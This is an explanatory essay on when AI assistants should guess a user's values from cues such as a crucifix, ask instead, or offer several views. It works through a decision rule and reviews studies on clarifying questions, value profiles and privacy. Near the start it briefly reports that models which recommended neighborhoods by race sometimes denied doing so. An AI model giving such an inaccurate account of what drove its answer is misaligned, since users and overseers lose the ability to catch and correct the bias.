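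The short question doesn't mention religion and would suit an atheist just as well. An assistant could ask it without seeing the wall. Stating an inference lets the user correct a mistake, but only if the model accurately reports what influenced its answer. Models that recommended neighborhoods based on race sometimes denied doing so.

An assistant can also combine these policies, for example by setting out several options and then asking which matters most.

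### A rule for guessing or asking

The earlier comparison of guessing and asking, based on the crucifix, extends to any cue. If p is the probability of a right guess, g the gain from one, l the loss from a wrong one and c the cost of asking, then

guessing yields pg − (1 − p)l, and asking yields g − c.

With p = 0.6, g = 1, l = 2 and c = 0.2, guessing yields 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and asking yields 0.8. The default answer counts as zero, so this guess is worse than not adapting at all. Guessing beats asking only if

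p > 1 − c / (g + l),

which is about 0.93 here. Other values give different results:

| | p | g | l | c | Guess | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, weak cue | 0.60 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Care home, very strong cue | 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Care home, user who hates questions | 0.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Suggesting a visitor from the parish | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.10 |

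Guessing is the best choice with the very strong cue and for the parish visitor, where little is at stake. For the user who hates questions, the default answer is better than guessing, which is better than asking.

Designers have long weighed the benefits of asking a question against its drawbacks. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz on using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties when doing so is worthwhile. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people, proposing that they ask when even their best available action could turn out much worse than what they would do if they knew everything relevant. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a good reason to ask, because an assistant can be very unsure whether the user has a parish and still lose little by guessing.

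The rule leaves out the possibility that the user will correct a wrong guess. Suppose the assistant states its inference, and the user corrects a mistake with probability k at a cost of m. The expected value is then

pg + (1 − p)[k(g − m) − (1 − k)l].

With the original numbers and m = 0.2, this is 0.81 if users correct 90% of wrong guesses and 0.36 if they correct half. A stated inference can do as well as a question, but only if users catch about nine mistakes in ten, and a tired user who skims the first line may not catch that many.

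Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this kind of calculation. Before asking a question, it simulates possible answers and estimates how much they would improve its response. In one test, it planned meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions. It also asked about a fifth as many questions as that model, and did about six points better than a policy of always asking.

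In a separate test on ambiguous questions, the assistant asked less when users could correct its answers afterwards. But in both tests, another AI model played the users. These simulated users always have a clear preference and explain it without embarrassment. A real person may be asking about the care home because they have no settled view. In that case, a question about their values won't yield the full g − c.

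The burden of asking is also hard to measure. *Value of Information* (2026) treats every question as equally burdensome and acknowledges that this simplifies how people experience mental effort. A third question about family life probably annoys a user more than the first did. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention. By the same logic, an assistant that asks about a parish visitor may leave the user with less patience for a later question about the care home.

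Finally, an assistant has to estimate p, and some models' confidence stays high when their accuracy falls. The rule also leaves out the moral objection to guessing, which can apply even when p is 1.

### How people respond to questions

People often welcome questions when they can see the point of them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied people who brought their own health questions to Google's AI models. Participants compared an assistant that answered immediately with one that first asked questions for several turns, and eight of ten preferred the second. One participant said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

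The placement of the questions mattered. In the next round, the assistant put them at varying points in longer answers, and only one participant answered them directly. Others didn't notice them or thought they were rhetorical.

The researchers then had 130 people try both an ordinary Gemini model and a version trained to ask questions. Participants rated the questioning version as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference on ease of use or on which they would choose next time. The questioning version also displayed its answers in a separate column, so the layout may explain part of the difference in ratings. Someone with a rash expects questions about it but may find a question about faith intrusive.

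Answering questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one proposed a two-week wait for a lock the user needed within a week.

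| | Without questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They were also more likely to accept a flawed reply when the error concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it concerned something else (43%).

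The experiment can't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of getting a reply that matches one's preferences, because the questions led to better-matched replies. In practice, users would experience both together. Suppose the user says that the mother wants to stay near her church, and the assistant recommends a flat next door to it, up two flights of stairs. The user may be so pleased about the church that they overlook the stairs, even though the conversation began with the mother's unsteadiness.

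There is still a case for asking despite these findings, because a silent guess can also produce a reply that feels right but contains a mistake. The findings suggest that an assistant should check its recommendation against everything the user has said, not just the latest answer.

### Several views without evasion

Offering several views can be a way of avoiding the question. If the user asks which room is safest for someone who is unsteady, "families see this differently" doesn't help. Even on the care-home question, listing opinions is less useful than explaining what each option costs, how much care it provides and how easily the family could reverse the decision.

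Still, people seem to accept balanced answers more readily than one might expect. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers to questions about 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. Some answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about tradeoffs. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5%. Approval was also within 10% of that for answers that took the rater's own side.

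The participants rated answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts, and none had to use an answer to make a decision. Their approval shows that they found the answers acceptable, but not necessarily useful. The researchers also chose issues with two recognizable sides, while the choice about the mother involves her wishes, her safety, the user's health and perhaps a brother who lives closer.

An evaluation can penalize an answer for including other people's views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which an AI judge estimates whether a particular user would feel that the whole reply represents their view. The judge often favors replies that take one stance over replies that present several. Training a model to score well on such a test could therefore teach it to take sides.

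The choice of views can also be skewed. In the study by Stray and colleagues, default answers from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models won more approval from liberals on average, while Grok's did not lean that way. A model that leans one way could skew a list of views by giving one of them better arguments. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that datasets of viewpoints record who proposed and validated each one, along with any disagreements over which views are defensible.

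Consulting one representative of each group wouldn't solve this. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI replies. People who rated the same reply gave different scores in 85.3% of cases, and agreement was low even among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political orientation. Models trained on different groups' ratings also behaved differently, so it matters whose ratings a developer uses.

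In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that representing disagreement within groups improved predictions of a country's survey results. They had models generate several perspectives for each demographic group, and the resulting predictions were 8% to 26% closer to the real results than those of a method that made one prediction per broad community. The study tested survey predictions, not advice, but it counts against a reply that offers "the Catholic view" and "the secular view." It would probably be better to organize the views by reason, such as duty to a parent, her safety, her own wishes and the limits of what a carer can do. The user can then recognize a reason without belonging to the group that supposedly holds it.

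### Using what a person has already said

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a short value profile can retain about a person. One language model read some of a person's past answers, such as judgments of whether a comment was toxic, and described the values behind them in plain language. Another model used this description to predict the person's other answers.

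The researchers measured usable information as the improvement in these predictions:

I(R) = H(nothing) − H(R).

Here R is what the model is told about the person, and H is the model's average prediction loss, which is higher when the model gives a low probability to the answer the person chose. For example, suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the person's past answers and 0.85 with a profile written from those answers. The past answers contain 0.20 of usable information and the profile contains 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the usable information.

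In the four largest datasets, the best profiles, which were only a few lines of text, kept over 70% of the information the model could use from the longer record. This figure is not the accuracy of the predictions.

Profiles were also more informative than demographics in four of the five datasets that included demographic data, though two of those four were small and gave noisy results. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions, in which the demographic data included political affiliation. This is not surprising, because political affiliation is closely related to political opinions. Combining profiles with demographics generally gave the best predictions.

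In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) got less encouraging results using answers from the World Values Survey. They gave GPT-4o facts about a respondent, or statements of the respondent's values, and had it predict that person's other answers. The model only had to choose the right side of a question in the broad version, but in the detailed version it also had to choose the right degree, such as "very secure" or "quite secure."

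| Basis for the prediction | Broad answers correct (%) | Detailed answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no information | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o with demographics | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o with 200 stated values | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| Small model trained on the survey, with 200 stated values | 74.7 | 60.6 |

With 50 stated values, GPT-4o got 60.6% of the broad answers right, almost the same as with demographics. Even with 200 values, it did worse than a rule that predicts the most common answer for everyone. The small trained model did much better with the same stated values, so they contained useful information that GPT-4o failed to use. GPT-4o is now very old, and a current model may use them better.

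The benefit also depended on the subject. With 200 stated values, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 37% to 73% on religious questions but stayed at 58% on economic ones. An assistant given a user's views on prayer may be able to predict their other religious views, but it shouldn't assume it can predict how they feel about spending their savings on a nurse. If the user has said what matters in this decision, the assistant can use that instead of a prediction.

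Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested profiles on requests for advice. They used questionnaires in which Americans had reported how much they cared about 19 values from Schwartz's theory. For each request, their system calculated

s = u × r,

where u is how much the user cares about a value compared with their other values, and r is the value's relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1). Suppose a user scores 1.0 on caring for family, 1.2 on tradition and −0.6 on independence, with relevance of 1, 0.5 and 1. The products are 1.0, 0.6 and −0.6. The system would tell the model to emphasize care and tradition and to give independence less weight.

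An AI judge then rated how strongly each reply expressed the relevant values, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the user's own priorities. The correlation was 0.13 when the model had no information about the user, and adding age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation left it unchanged. It rose to 0.29 when the model had the full profile, to 0.37 when it had only the values selected for the request, and to 0.52 when the researchers also trained the model to express particular values.

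Human readers noticed a much smaller difference. On a six-point scale, they rated the presence of the selected values at 4.62 in replies that used them and 4.44 in ordinary replies. The study also didn't measure whether replies helped the user, only whether they expressed the user's values. The system instructs the model to play down values the user ranks low, so replies could offer fewer options, much as they would if the model guessed the user's values from the crucifix.

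An assistant can match a person's values and still disagree with that person. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offered 121 people three AI advisors for everyday dilemmas. One advisor matched both the decision a person's measured values favored and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. People most often chose the advisor that matched only their reasons (40% of choices). In the living-room case, that advisor might say, "Because you care about her so much, consider a home with nurses on site."

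The researchers inferred the favored decision from questionnaire scores, so some participants may have preferred the opposite one. Even so, the result gives little support for assuming that users want an assistant to repeat their presumed views.

Saved profiles also go out of date. Poole and Jahanbakhsh treat values as stable, which may be reasonable for broad priorities, but Jiang and colleagues note that preferences change with time and context. A user who saved "I'd never put Mum in a home" may feel differently after two years of dementia. An assistant could store the date and the user's own words with each preference, and check with the user before relying on an old one for a serious decision. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles, which would also help correct values a model has inferred wrongly.

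Editing a profile doesn't remove the privacy risk, because the more accurate a profile is, the more it reveals. It collects in one place what a thief or an advertiser would otherwise have to piece together. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that replies matched to a person's values are likely to be more persuasive, so anyone who wants to influence that person could use the same profile. For example, a chain of care homes could present the same building as a sacrifice for family to one customer and as freedom to another. Poole and Jahanbakhsh call for informed consent that users can withdraw, as EU law already requires when the consent covers religious beliefs.

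### How the cue and the stakes change the choice

The same assistant can reasonably follow different policies for different requests:

| Request | Visual cue | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| What to cook tonight | Halal label on a packet | Choose a dish that fits, and say why |
| Whether to marry someone | Religious picture on the wall | Ask a short question and set out several views |
| Whether a sick father should have an operation | Rosary by the bed | Give all the medical options and ask what he wants |
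| How to vote | Campaign poster in the background | Give balanced information and use only priorities the user names |

A halal label is relevant to a recipe, though many people who aren't Muslim buy halal food. Suggesting pork to an observant Muslim is a serious mistake, while suggesting a chickpea stew to someone who eats everything does almost no harm. The assistant can therefore avoid pork without deciding what the user believes, and add a line such as "I kept this halal to match your stock cubes." The assistant should ask about a gluten-free label, because the user may have a disease that makes even small amounts of gluten harmful.

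With marriage, the cue is much weaker and the possible harm much larger. A religious picture doesn't show whether the user, the partner or a parent cares about marrying within the faith. The assistant would do well to ask what is holding the user back, since it could be doubt, family pressure or fear of the partner. Stating a guess about religion could make things worse if a relative reads the screen.

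For medical decisions, hardly any photo could meet the decision rule's standard. If a wrong guess would do twenty times as much harm as a right one would do good, and the penalty for asking is still 0.2, guessing beats asking only when p is above 1 − 0.2/21, or about 99%. Also, the relevant values are the father's, and the rosary may belong to whoever sits with him. If he might refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, the assistant can say that some patients do and suggest telling the surgeon early, but it should still describe the transfusion.

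Voting is different because a slanted answer can matter even if every user is happy with it. The rule counts gains and losses for one person, while an assistant that reinforces each voter's presumed loyalties affects an election. Users may still want help applying their own priorities. If someone says they care most about rents and hospital waiting times, the assistant can compare the candidates on those two issues, but it shouldn't add a third because it saw a poster.

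An assistant's assumptions also matter more when it acts on someone's behalf. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants rejected all three advisors in 12% of choices about whom to consult, but in 38% of choices about which one could act for them. A user might gladly read a list of care homes based on saved preferences but object if the assistant used them to reserve a room.
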